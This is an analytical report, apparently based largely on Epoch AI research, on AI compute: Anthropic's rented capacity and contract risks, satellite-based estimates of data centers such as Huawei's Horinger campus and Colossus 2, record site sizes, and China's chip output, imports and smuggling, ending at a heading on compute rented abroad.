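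Anthropic seems to have paid a high price. Google later agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs, starting in October. If these are Blackwells, as Epoch AI presumes, Google will pay about $4.50 per H100e-hour. At that price, Anthropic's $1.25 billion a month would rent about 380,000 H100e, which is equivalent to all of Colossus 1 plus 100,000 H100e in Colossus 2.

For comparison, Kobie (2026) describes in *Reports* a six-year, $45 billion deal between Anthropic and the neocloud Nscale for 460 megawatts. If the 460 megawatts is IT power and the chips are as efficient as B200s, Anthropic is paying only about $1.50 per H100e-hour. Compute that is available immediately and easy to cancel may cost about three times as much as compute ordered years ahead.

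### What a tenant controls

A developer that rents chips decides what to run on them. Anthropic has built software that divides its work among several clouds and types of chips, which makes it easier to replace a supplier. It has also added suppliers quickly. *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a six-year contract with Volta, which had just launched.

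The tenant doesn't control what happens when a contract ends. Musk described Anthropic's original arrangement with SpaceX as a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice, and said SpaceX had asked for the short term. The companies have since expanded the arrangement. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) identifies two agreements in Anthropic's October prospectus, worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Either side can give notice on one from January 2027 and on the other from March. If Anthropic still pays the same price per H100e as Google, it would be renting over 900,000 H100e that it could lose by the end of May.

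It may not have replacements by then. A November amendment to the prospectus lists $213.8 billion of other arrangements that can be terminated or that depend on a supplier's financing, buildings or approvals. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculates in *Anthropic, Amended* that only $4.3 billion of this falls before October 2027.

Anthropic's largest suppliers are also its competitors. Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could put their own compute needs first and could learn about its business from the capacity it orders. All three have reasons to keep Anthropic supplied, since they have invested in it and use its models. SpaceX is a more awkward supplier, because its own AI lab could use the chips it rents to Anthropic.

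Paying for compute is a bigger risk for Anthropic than for most buyers of cloud services. Kahn notes that Anthropic owes much of the money whether or not it uses the compute, while many of its customers can reduce their usage with little or no notice. Anthropic can afford its current bills. It spent 48 cents on compute for every dollar of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, down from $2.51 in early 2025, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, and it had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. But its future commitments are several times larger than those reserves. Published totals range from $517 billion to about $800 billion, partly because some leave out chip leases.

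Anthropic is trying to depend less on the big clouds through a program called Anthropic Direct. Its partners find the land and power and run the data centers, and Anthropic leases the computing equipment for five years, at a total of $125.2 billion. In July, Anthropic agreed to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026). Hong (2026), in *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers*, reports that Anthropic has bought its own power generation equipment. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic skips six-year waitlist with massive $3.4 billion gas turbine generator deal* reports that the equipment's capacity is 1.7 gigawatts.

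These deals make ownership harder to define. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* describes how investors led by Apollo committed $34.5 billion in loans for more than 1 gigawatt of TPU systems. A company created for the deal owns the systems and leases them to Anthropic, whose payments service the debt. Broadcom backs $30 billion of the loans if Anthropic defaults. Legally, Anthropic still leases the chips, but analysts could reasonably count them as Anthropic's under Epoch AI's test of control.

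### How fast could their share grow?

OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 18% of the world's running compute at the end of 2025, or 24% with a two-quarter lag. Epoch AI uses a simple example to show how quickly that could change. Suppose two developers have 20% of the total and quadruple their compute every year, while the world's compute triples. They are growing a third faster than the world, so their share is multiplied by 4/3 each year:

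**Share after t years = 20% × (4/3)ᵗ**

The last column below shows how much of each year's new compute they would need.

| Year | Share of all compute | Share of that year's new compute |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | |
| 1 | 27% | 30% |
| 2 | 36% | 40% |
| 3 | 47% | 53% |
| 4 | 63% | 71% |
| 5 | 84% | 95% |

Their share doubles in about two and a half years and would reach 100% midway through the sixth year. The trend would have to break sooner, because by the fifth year the two developers would need nearly all new chips. After that, they could grow only as fast as the world's total compute. Higher prices would probably slow them earlier, and other companies already hold long contracts for much of the existing compute.

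The gap in growth rates may be wider in 2026 than in the example. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Because newer chips provide more compute per dollar, that could buy about four times as much computing power. In the spring, outside forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5–6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026. If both quadruple their compute in 2026 while the world's running compute grows 2.6×, their combined share will rise from 18% to about 28%.

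Colossus 1 and an expansion of Amazon's Indiana campus alone would have brought Anthropic to almost 1.7 million H100e by mid-2026, close to OpenAI's total six months earlier. ServerNews' *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд* (2026) cites The Information's count of 14.8 gigawatts of capacity that Anthropic had contracted since October 2025. At a B200's efficiency, 14.8 gigawatts of IT power would support about 18 million H100e, more than the world had running at the end of 2025. Anthropic will receive that capacity over several years, if its suppliers build it.

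## Colossus 2 and Huawei Horinger: measuring data centers from satellite images

Outsiders can estimate a data center's compute even if its owner publishes nothing. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, and the cooling units that remove it usually stand on the roof or beside the building. Analysts count these units in satellite images, work out how much power the chips inside could draw, and make an educated guess about which chips they are.

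The quality of an estimate from satellite images depends on what else analysts know about the site. Huawei has built one of China's largest AI data centers in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, and estimates of its compute are based mostly on images and assumptions. For SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, the largest known AI data center, analysts also have chip counts from a prospectus, turbine counts, permits and utility documents.

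### From cleared land to H100e

The procedure in Epoch AI's *Methodology* has six steps:

1. Find the site from news, company statements or permits.
2. Date its construction from a series of images.
3. Count and measure the cooling units.
4. Estimate how much heat they can remove, and from that the IT power.
5. Assign the chips that the owner was probably buying shortly before the building opened.
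6. Convert the chips to H100e.

News reports provide many of the leads. The New York Times alerted Epoch AI to Amazon data centers in Mississippi. Researchers searched images of Madison County, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings because they looked like Amazon's data centers in Indiana. A large flat-roofed building could also be a warehouse, so the researchers look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation.

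American data centers normally need air quality permits because their diesel backup generators pollute. The permit documents list the number and size of the generators, and companies often install enough to run the whole site, so their total capacity indicates roughly how much power the site uses. This method is becoming less reliable for the largest AI data centers, because some have much less backup capacity than they would need to run the whole site.

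Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites have a resolution of about ten meters, which is enough to date land clearing and new roofs. Counting fans requires commercial images with a resolution of 30 centimeters or better. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* puts the price of commercial images at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer.

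For the cooling step, Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model predicts how much heat a unit can remove from its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. The IT power follows from that:

**IT power = heat removed per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

The overhead is there because the cooling system also removes heat from lighting and power supplies.

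A Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model estimates their total cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit for the same building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. The industry's standard conversion is one "ton" of cooling, or 4,396 watts, for every 3 gallons per minute, so the permit implies 211.7 MW.

Satellite images don't show the chips, so Epoch AI infers their type from when a building opened. It usually assumes a one-quarter deployment lag, and on that basis assigns B200s to a Microsoft building that opened in mid-2025. The number of chips is the building's IT power divided by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network.

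### Horinger: four buildings, three of them running

Contractors began clearing land for Huawei's campus in October 2023. It has three zones, West, South and North, all with nearly identical three-story buildings. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) left out the North zone because its buildings have far fewer cooling towers. Modern AI servers tend to use more than ten times the industry average power for the same amount of space, so the North zone probably has no powerful AI chips.

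That left four apparently complete buildings with dense cooling, two in the West zone and two in the South. The cooling model gives them a total IT power capacity of 286 MW.

Cottier and Bye then looked for signs that the buildings were in use. One image appears to show water vapor above a cooling tower. In others, some fans have colored "ghosts" around them because the satellite records different colors at slightly different moments and the blades move in between. Three buildings showed signs of operation. The fourth was complete by September 2026, according to a local government announcement, and Epoch AI expected it to start up in December.

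Epoch AI also assumes that some racks are empty. It multiplies each building's capacity by about 76%, the reported rack occupancy for the whole Horinger New Area. At that rate, the four buildings would use 216 MW of their 286 MW capacity, and the three that are running would use 170 MW.

| Building | Starts running | Campus IT power in use | Campus compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (West) | June 2025 | 42 MW | 19,000 H100e |
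| 4 (South) | May 2026 | 87 MW | 41,000 H100e |
| 5 (South) | August 2026 | 170 MW | 81,000 H100e |
| 2 (West) | December 2026 (forecast) | 216 MW | 104,000 H100e |
| 6 (South) | February 2028 (forecast) | 351 MW | 141,000 H100e |

Building 5 adds almost twice as much power as Building 4, although they look much alike, presumably because it has more cooling equipment.

Cottier and Bye assigned the chips using Huawei's estimated sales and a four-month lag. Building 1 gets mostly Ascend 910Cs and some older 910Bs, and the others get only 910Cs. This gives the three running buildings about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, which need about 1,500 watts of IT power each. At 0.76 H100e per chip, the 910Cs provide about 80,000 H100e. The 910Bs add roughly 1,000, for a total of 81,000.

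The 90% interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000, a factor of almost four. The rack occupancy figure used in the estimate is for a district with many data centers, not Huawei's buildings in particular. If Huawei's racks were all full, the central estimate would be 107,000.

To check that the result was plausible, Cottier and Bye compared it with the 907,000 910Cs Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026. Horinger would have used about 11% of them by August. That share is reasonable for one of Huawei's biggest sites, but 5% or 25% would have been too, so the check only rules out very large errors.

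The dates are also uncertain. In September 2026, Epoch AI's data showed Horinger's power doubling to 95 MW in July 2025. The current timeline puts the second building's opening ten months later, in May 2026. Opening dates also affect the chip estimate, because Epoch AI uses them to decide which chips to assign to a building.

### Colossus 2: a prospectus, turbines and cooling

SpaceX's prospectus gives the number of Nvidia chips in each cluster at Colossus 2 and the "compute power" they need. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) uses satellite images to work out when each cluster started running.

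| Date | Chips so far | Server power | IT power | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 110,000 | 210 MW | 239 MW | 278,000 H100e |
| April 2026 | 220,000 | 430 MW | 490 MW | 556,000 H100e |
| June 2026 | 440,000 | 830 MW | 946 MW | 1,112,000 H100e |

Epoch AI interprets "compute power" as the power of the servers without the network, so it adds 14% to get IT power. The chips' ratings support this. The first cluster's 210 MW is about 1,910 watts per chip, which is closer to the roughly 1,840 watts a B200 should need with its share of the server than to the roughly 2,090 it should need if the network is also included.

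The compute figure for Colossus 2 comes from the company rather than from satellite images, which provide the dates and a check on the power. In June, the visible cooling equipment could support about 850 MW of IT power and the turbines about 900 MW. Both are within about 10% of the 946 MW derived from the prospectus.

Counting turbines is useful at this site because, as of May 2026, it had no grid connection and got all its power from gas turbines at a former power plant in Southaven, just across the Mississippi border. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* counts about 59 turbines in images from mid-May, with a combined capacity of about 1.3 GW. At the usual facility overhead of 1.4, they could supply about 930 MW of IT equipment. That is an upper limit, since operators normally keep some turbines in reserve.

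Two counts of turbine capacity in 2025 roughly agree. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* (2025) reports about 460 MW running or under construction, and Cleanview counts 495 MW by late in the year.

The 2026 counts agree less well. Civil rights and environmental groups that sued xAI in April thought there were 33 turbines, and Mississippi's environmental regulator later confirmed 46. The counts may differ partly because xAI was adding turbines all spring. But the installations in Cleanview's own timeline also add up to 46, with a capacity of about 1 GW, enough for only about 710 MW of IT equipment. Perhaps some of the 59 had arrived but weren't connected.

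Permits would have been misleading here. In March 2026, Mississippi approved 41 permanent generators with a capacity of roughly 1.2 GW, but xAI hadn't installed any of them by mid-May. The turbines in use were on trailers, which the regulator exempts from permits for up to a year. An estimate based on the permit would have got the capacity about right, but it would have counted generators that hadn't been installed. The Memphis utility's documents are vaguer, because in May 2025 it was still studying grid connections of anywhere from 260 MW to 1.1 GW.

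Images also cast doubt on Elon Musk's claim in January 2026 that Colossus 2 was a gigawatt data center. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* (2026) reports that Epoch AI found only about 350 MW of cooling. The 550,000 Blackwell chips that xAI advertised would have needed about 1.2 GW of IT power. Epoch AI predicted the site would reach 1 GW in May. Its later estimates indicate that total facility power passed 1 GW sometime between early April and mid-June.

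With 1.1 million H100e, Colossus 2 had about 14 times as much compute as Horinger but only 5.6 times as much IT power. The rest of the gap comes from the chips, since Horinger needs about 2,100 watts of IT power per H100e and Colossus 2 needs about 850.

The gap has widened since. By early December 2026, Epoch AI listed Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW and 1.475 million H100e, about 18 times Horinger's central estimate. Even the top of Horinger's interval is less than a tenth of Colossus 2's total.

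### How close are the estimates?

Epoch AI has obtained the true cooling capacity of two buildings, and its model's estimates were almost exactly right for both. At other sites where it had a reference value, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that value.

These results make the model look more accurate than it is. Some of the reference values were estimates, and Epoch AI adjusted the model after seeing the reference data, which reduced the largest errors. According to the product specifications, a cooling unit's real capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's prediction, depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch AI thinks that about 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which is probably a better guide to the accuracy of an estimate for a new site.

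Several imperfect sources can narrow the range. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Epoch AI had six estimates based on company reports, cooling and chips. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building, and it settled on 147 MW. For Colossus 1, the Federation of American Scientists reports a range of 200–500 MW from cooling equipment, compared with a published figure of 300 MW. (Its author had worked on Epoch AI's database, so this wasn't an outside test.)

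In the worst known error, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers at a Microsoft building in Wisconsin. As a result, its first estimate for the building was 1.5 GW, which was implausible for the building's size.

Images are better at showing whether a building exists and how complete it is. In April 2025, Khazna, a data center company in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures of its Ajman data center were complete. An image taken less than three weeks earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the steelwork was only nearing completion in August.

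Satellite images reveal little about the number and type of chips in a data center, as Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024. They said the same about power use, which was too pessimistic, at least for large sites with visible cooling. All the comparisons of power and cooling above come from American sites, and the method may work less well in China, where there are fewer public documents to correct a mistake.

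### The largest site since 2024

Epoch AI has traced which data center had the most compute at each point since August 2024. The last two rows come from its later estimates for Colossus 2.

| Date | Largest known site | Owner | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Papillion | Google | 80,000 |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | SpaceX (xAI) | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | SpaceX (xAI) | 200,000 |
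| June 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 370,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 470,000 |
| February 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 490,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 760,000 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | SpaceX (xAI) | 1,112,000 |
| December 2026 | Colossus 2 | SpaceX (xAI) | 1,475,000 |

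The record has doubled about every seven months, or grown 3.3× a year. Epoch AI tested the trend by randomly changing the sizes and dates within their likely errors, and most of the resulting growth rates were between 2.3× and 5.1×. These errors also make some changes of leader doubtful. Prometheus overtook New Carlisle in February 2026 by only 20,000 H100e, but the estimate for either site could easily be off by 100,000.

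The record for IT power has grown more slowly, doubling every ten months, from 237 MW at Papillion in August 2024 to 946 MW at Colossus 2 in June 2026. Together, the two trends imply that compute per megawatt at record-size sites grows by roughly 40% a year.

The site with the most power doesn't always have the most compute. In early November 2026, New Carlisle had 1,037 MW of power and Colossus 2 had 946 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). But New Carlisle uses Amazon's less efficient Trainium2 chips and had only 818,000 H100e, while Stargate Abilene had over a million with 824 MW.

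Epoch AI's forecast for Colossus 2 has held up well. In November 2025, *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* predicted 1.4 million H100e in 2026. The December total of 1.475 million is almost exactly on the seven-month trend. To stay on the trend, the record would have to reach about 5 million around the end of 2027, which looks harder. In June, Epoch AI expected a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, to have 3.5 million H100e by November 2027, but its *AI data centers updates* lists an October cut to 2.25 million.

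The largest data center isn't necessarily the largest training cluster. Epoch AI counts buildings up to about 10 kilometers apart as one site, whether or not a network connects them, and an owner can divide a site among several users. A developer could also train one model across several campuses, although this is still uncommon.

### Unknown chips and missing sites

An estimate of a data center's compute can be badly wrong even when the power estimate is right, because compute also depends on which chips the site contains. In November 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate for Huawei's campus in Wuhu from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e, while its power estimate barely changed, from 199 to 197 MW. It had assumed that the site contained only 910Cs. It now assumes that there are four types of chips and that almost half of the chips are Nvidia H20s.

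Cottier and Bye had searched China's main data center hubs and named Wuhu as one of only two sites likely to match or exceed Horinger. Given the lower estimate, Wuhu is probably smaller than Horinger.

The other is a campus in Ulanqab run by the Chinese company VNET, with an estimated 123,000 H100e. VNET rents out space, so it may own none of the chips. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) names ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, only as their possible owner and user. The Cedar Rapids site in the US has the same problem. It belongs to QTS, a data center landlord, and Epoch AI lists Meta as the chips' owner and user but marks both as speculative. You can't tell from images alone who controls a leased hall, and a wrong guess would credit hundreds of thousands of H100e to the wrong company.

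Mixed use and half-empty buildings are also hard to detect. A turning fan shows that something inside is producing heat, but the building could be full of AI chips, a quarter full, or running ordinary cloud servers in some of its halls. Thermal images from drones can help, and Epoch AI has used them for some sites.

Then there are the sites that nobody has found. Epoch AI's database has grown quickly, but its coverage is hard to pin down:

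| Date | Sites | Share of world AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 13 | about 15% |
| March 2026 | | 26% |
| September 2026 | 86 | 44% |
| December 2026 | 99 | 46% (90% interval 30–79%) |

The interval is wide because both the compute at the known sites and the world total are uncertain. For example, the March figure divides the 5.2 million H100e at known sites by the 20.2 million that chip designers had sold up to one quarter earlier. Assuming a deployment lag of two quarters instead of one would lower the world total to about 16 million and raise the coverage of the same sites to 33%.

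Epoch AI looks for the largest data centers first, so most of the compute it misses is probably in sites under 100 MW. These sites attract less news coverage, and many occupy existing buildings in cities. Some large data centers are also difficult to measure. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Commercial databases may be more complete. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* (2026) describes a SemiAnalysis database of 5,000 facilities, but only paying customers can examine it.

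A very large site in China could still be missing. The AI developer Z.ai has built a 1 GW data center with only Chinese chips and switched part of it on, according to an anonymous source cited in Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips*. If it were full and as efficient as Horinger, it would have 340,000 to 480,000 H100e, depending on whether the gigawatt includes cooling. That would take 470,000 to 660,000 Ascend 910Cs, more than half of all Huawei had sold by March 2026. Most of the building is therefore probably still empty, unless Z.ai has another supplier or is using newer chips.

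## China: chips made, imported, smuggled and rented abroad

China had about 1.8 million H100e of AI compute at the end of 2025, or 9% of the world total. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 2.8 million, mostly because nobody knows how many chips smugglers brought in. These figures exclude compute that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

### Export controls, 2022 to 2026

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) says the aim is to limit exports that would help China's military modernization and surveillance. The US has changed the rules repeatedly since, and China has added its own restrictions.

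| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China |
| October 2023 | The US widens the restrictions, and Nvidia designs the weaker H20 to comply |
| December 2024 | The US restricts sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) |
| April 2025 | The US requires licenses for the H20, which halts sales |
| July 2025 | The US lifts the H20 restrictions, but China then restricts imports |
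| January 2026 | The US starts to consider H200 sales case by case |
| August 2026 | China admits its first H200s |
| November 2026 | The US restricts the renting of chips to Chinese companies, and Nvidia stops shipping H200s to China |

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to the H200's performance. The Institute for Progress estimated that the rule could permit exports of up to a million chips, although exporters had to certify that the sales wouldn't reduce supply to US customers. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, Tang and Tran (2026) expected the sales to ease Chinese developers' compute shortage in the short term.

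Few Nvidia H200 chips reached China, and *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) still called deliveries negligible in July. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that when Beijing admitted the first H200s in August, US licenses allowed each buyer up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. The chips passed through the US so that Washington could collect a 25% tariff, according to *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026).

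*Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) puts these sales at $2.4 billion in the quarter to October 2026. At $25,600 per Hopper, the figure used earlier for Nvidia's sales, that is about 94,000 chips, or 94,000 H100e. Nvidia's interim chief executive announced on November 17 that the shipments had stopped, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

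H100e understates how useful these chips are to Chinese developers. The Institute for Progress estimates that H200s roughly match Blackwells on many inference workloads, and that a training cluster built from Hoppers would cost about 50% more than an equally capable one built from Blackwells.

### Legal imports: many weak chips

Chinese companies bought almost $18 billion of H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the April 2025 ban. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) converts that spending to about 220,000 H100e. At $12,200 per chip, it would have bought nearly 1.5 million H20s. OpenAI used fewer chips at the end of 2025, but OpenAI's chips had about eight times the compute of those H20s.

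Peak arithmetic speed understates how useful the H20 is. US rules limited that speed, but the chip has more memory bandwidth than an H100, so it is much better for running models than for training them.

Before October 2023, Nvidia also legally sold China the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with slower links between chips. Both did arithmetic as fast as the originals, so a modest number of H800s would add as much to the H100e count as hundreds of thousands of H20s.

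### Huawei's output

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, when Nvidia sold 4.5 million. If Huawei's chips were all 910Cs, their computing power would total about 610,000 H100e. But some were older 910Bs, which have about half the computing power. If half were 910Bs, the total would be about 460,000 H100e.

Epoch AI expects 1.5 million chips in 2026, an estimate based on where the memory for each model could come from. In the H100e column below, each 910C counts as 0.77 H100 equivalents and each 950 as 0.51.

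| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by 2025 | 430,000 | 331,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 871,000 |

Epoch AI's own total is 880,000 H100e, less than 4% of the 23 million it expects Nvidia to ship. The Wall Street Journal also reported 1.5 million chips, but that was the number Huawei expected to ship, so it is better evidence of Huawei's plans than of its production.

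Huawei's new 950 is rated slower at 8-bit arithmetic than the 910C it replaces. The 910C has two logic dies of about 665 square millimeters each, many of them reportedly made by TSMC. The 950 depends much more on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, and its two dies are only about 400 square millimeters each. A larger die is more likely to contain a defect, so Huawei probably shrank the dies to get more working chips from each wafer. The 950 makes up for some of the lost speed with 4-bit arithmetic, at which it reaches 2 quadrillion operations per second, compared with 13.5 quadrillion for Nvidia's B300.

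Other analysts think Huawei makes much less. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, cites an Institute for Progress estimate of 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents for 2026, compared with 6.89 million for the US. At 2.53 H100e per B300, Huawei's range is 157,000 to 405,000 H100e, and even the top of that range is less than half of Epoch AI's figure. The choice of unit may explain some of the gap, since Huawei's 950 counts as 20% of a B300 at 8 bits but only 15% at 4 bits.

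The disagreement matters for policy. The Institute for Progress also calculated that a million H200s would give Chinese labs about four times as much compute as China could make in 2026, which implies domestic output of around 250,000 H100e. If Epoch AI is right about Huawei, those H200s would add only slightly more compute than Huawei itself produces.

### Why memory is the limit

China has only just begun to make HBM in quantity. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before the December 2024 controls took effect, enough for 1 to 2 million Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on smuggled memory and on two Chinese manufacturers, CXMT and the much smaller XMC.

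Epoch AI breaks down the gap between Nvidia and a Huawei that uses only Chinese HBM into two factors:

**Nvidia's output ÷ Huawei's output = ratio of usable HBM × ratio of compute per gigabyte of HBM**

In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte, which would make its output about 200 times as large. The stockpile, smuggling and the slower memory in Huawei's 950PR narrow the actual gap to about 26 times. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's memory advantage to fall to 11 times by 2028, because CXMT is expanding fast, but its advantage in compute per gigabyte to rise to 9 times. Huawei would then make around 1 million H100e a year, and Nvidia about 100 times as much.

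The second factor grows because SMIC can't match TSMC's manufacturing. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. Without the most advanced lithography machines, SMIC will probably stay at around half of TSMC's density through 2030.

The 2028 estimate probably slightly understates what Huawei will make, because it assumes that every chip uses Chinese HBM, and half of Huawei's chips in 2026 don't use HBM at all. Another 750,000 chips like the 950PR would add almost 40% to the million H100e, though Huawei's published plans don't include them. Smuggling more HBM would also raise output, but Epoch AI calculates that even smuggling ten times Huawei's domestic supply, at a cost of over $40 billion, would bring its output to only about 11% of Nvidia's.

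In an optimistic scenario for 2030, Epoch AI assumes that China starts 2 million memory wafers a month and uses 30% of them for HBM. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100e of chips that year. This is far above the 2028 figure, but Nvidia's annual output may exceed it by 2026.

Measured by memory bandwidth instead of peak arithmetic, Huawei's output from Chinese HBM rises from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028. Huawei also connects more chips into one system. Its CloudMatrix has 384 chips of 0.77 H100e each, giving it about 1.6 times the computing power of Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell rack. But software problems often keep users from getting that advantage. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, it couldn't complete a training run, even with help from engineers Huawei sent.

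Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba also make AI chips and compete with Huawei for memory. Epoch AI assumes Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026. The remaining 25% would be enough for about 70,000 chips with as much memory as Huawei's 950DT, although the other companies may also have stockpiles.

### Smuggled chips: two ways to estimate a secret

Epoch AI puts the compute smuggled into China through 2025 at 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It made two estimates, one from evidence of chips leaving the legal supply chain and another from evidence of chips on sale in China.

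For the first, it listed publicly alleged cases of diversion, which add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for almost 90% of the compute:

- **Supermicro:** US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers through a front company. Epoch AI counts this as about 141,000 H100e. The indictment says explicitly that $510 million of servers reached China, but it also alleges that most of the front company's orders went there.
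- **Megaspeed:** Bloomberg reported that this Singaporean cloud company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but that Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI counts the missing 50,000 as 111,000 H100e. The chips could be somewhere other than China.

The model then reduces these figures, because some allegations may be false and some chips may not have arrived, and raises them to allow for undetected smuggling. Its median assumption is that 25% of diverted compute is detected, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Dividing 282,000 by 25% would give 1.1 million H100e, but the model's estimate is 530,000 because it discounts the allegations by roughly half.

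The detection rate is close to a guess. Epoch AI gives an interval of 10% to 80% in the main text but 10% to 60% in a footnote. Using a rate of 10% instead of 25% would multiply the estimate by 2.5.

The resale estimate is the number of dealers multiplied by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters from the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times found roughly 70 to 100 sellers in 2024, with deals ranging from a handful of chips to a couple of thousand. If 75 dealers sold an average of 2,000 chips each a year, the total would be 150,000. Epoch AI also assumes that about 18% of smuggled chips bypass dealers, which would raise the total to 183,000. Its full model gives 700,000 H100e for 2024 and 2025 together, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

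Epoch AI combines the two estimates by averaging random draws from each, with more weight on diversion. The result is still closer to the resale estimate, because both distributions have a long upper tail and averaging draws from them raises the median. Averaging also narrows the interval, which is justified only if the errors in the two estimates are largely independent.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, had estimated chip smuggling into China in 2024, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended the estimate to 2025.

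| | Chips, earlier estimates | Chips, Epoch AI | H100e, earlier estimates | H100e, Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 136,000 (CNAS) | 169,000 | 103,000 (CNAS) | 159,000 |
| 2025 | 216,000 (ChinaTalk) | 280,000 | 312,000 (ChinaTalk) | 480,000 |

Epoch AI's H100e totals are about 50% higher in both years, mainly because it thinks smugglers moved newer chips. It assumes 83% of the 2024 chips were Hoppers, compared with 67% for CNAS, and about half of the 2025 chips were Blackwells. The similar chip counts are only weak evidence that the estimates are right, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed CNAS's assumptions about dealers.

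SemiAnalysis gives a higher figure in *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), which says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If that is IT power, it would be about 1 million H100e if the chips were all H100s, or 1.8 million if they were all B200s. The figure is from late 2026, so it could be consistent with Epoch AI's estimate if smuggling continued at a high rate.

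Some of their evidence is public. China's customs records show 75 times as much server value coming from Taiwan as Taiwan's records show going to China. Much of the gap arises because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it sends them, so a Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia counts as trade between the two only in China's figures. The records also cover ordinary servers, which are legal to sell.

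The prices are more suspicious. Servers arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia in 2026 had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000. A server with eight B200s would cost about $410,000 (eight chips at $37,200 each, plus 38% for the rest of the server), while ordinary servers cost far less.

Nanos and colleagues put the suspicious trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. If all $11 billion were spent on eight-B200 servers for China at $400,000 each, it would buy 220,000 chips, or about 560,000 H100e, which is more than Epoch AI's estimate for all of 2025. The actual figure for this trade is probably lower, because some of the money would have bought ordinary servers or licensed H200s. But Nanos and colleagues think even more chips reach China by re-export from the US.

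### Compute rented abroad

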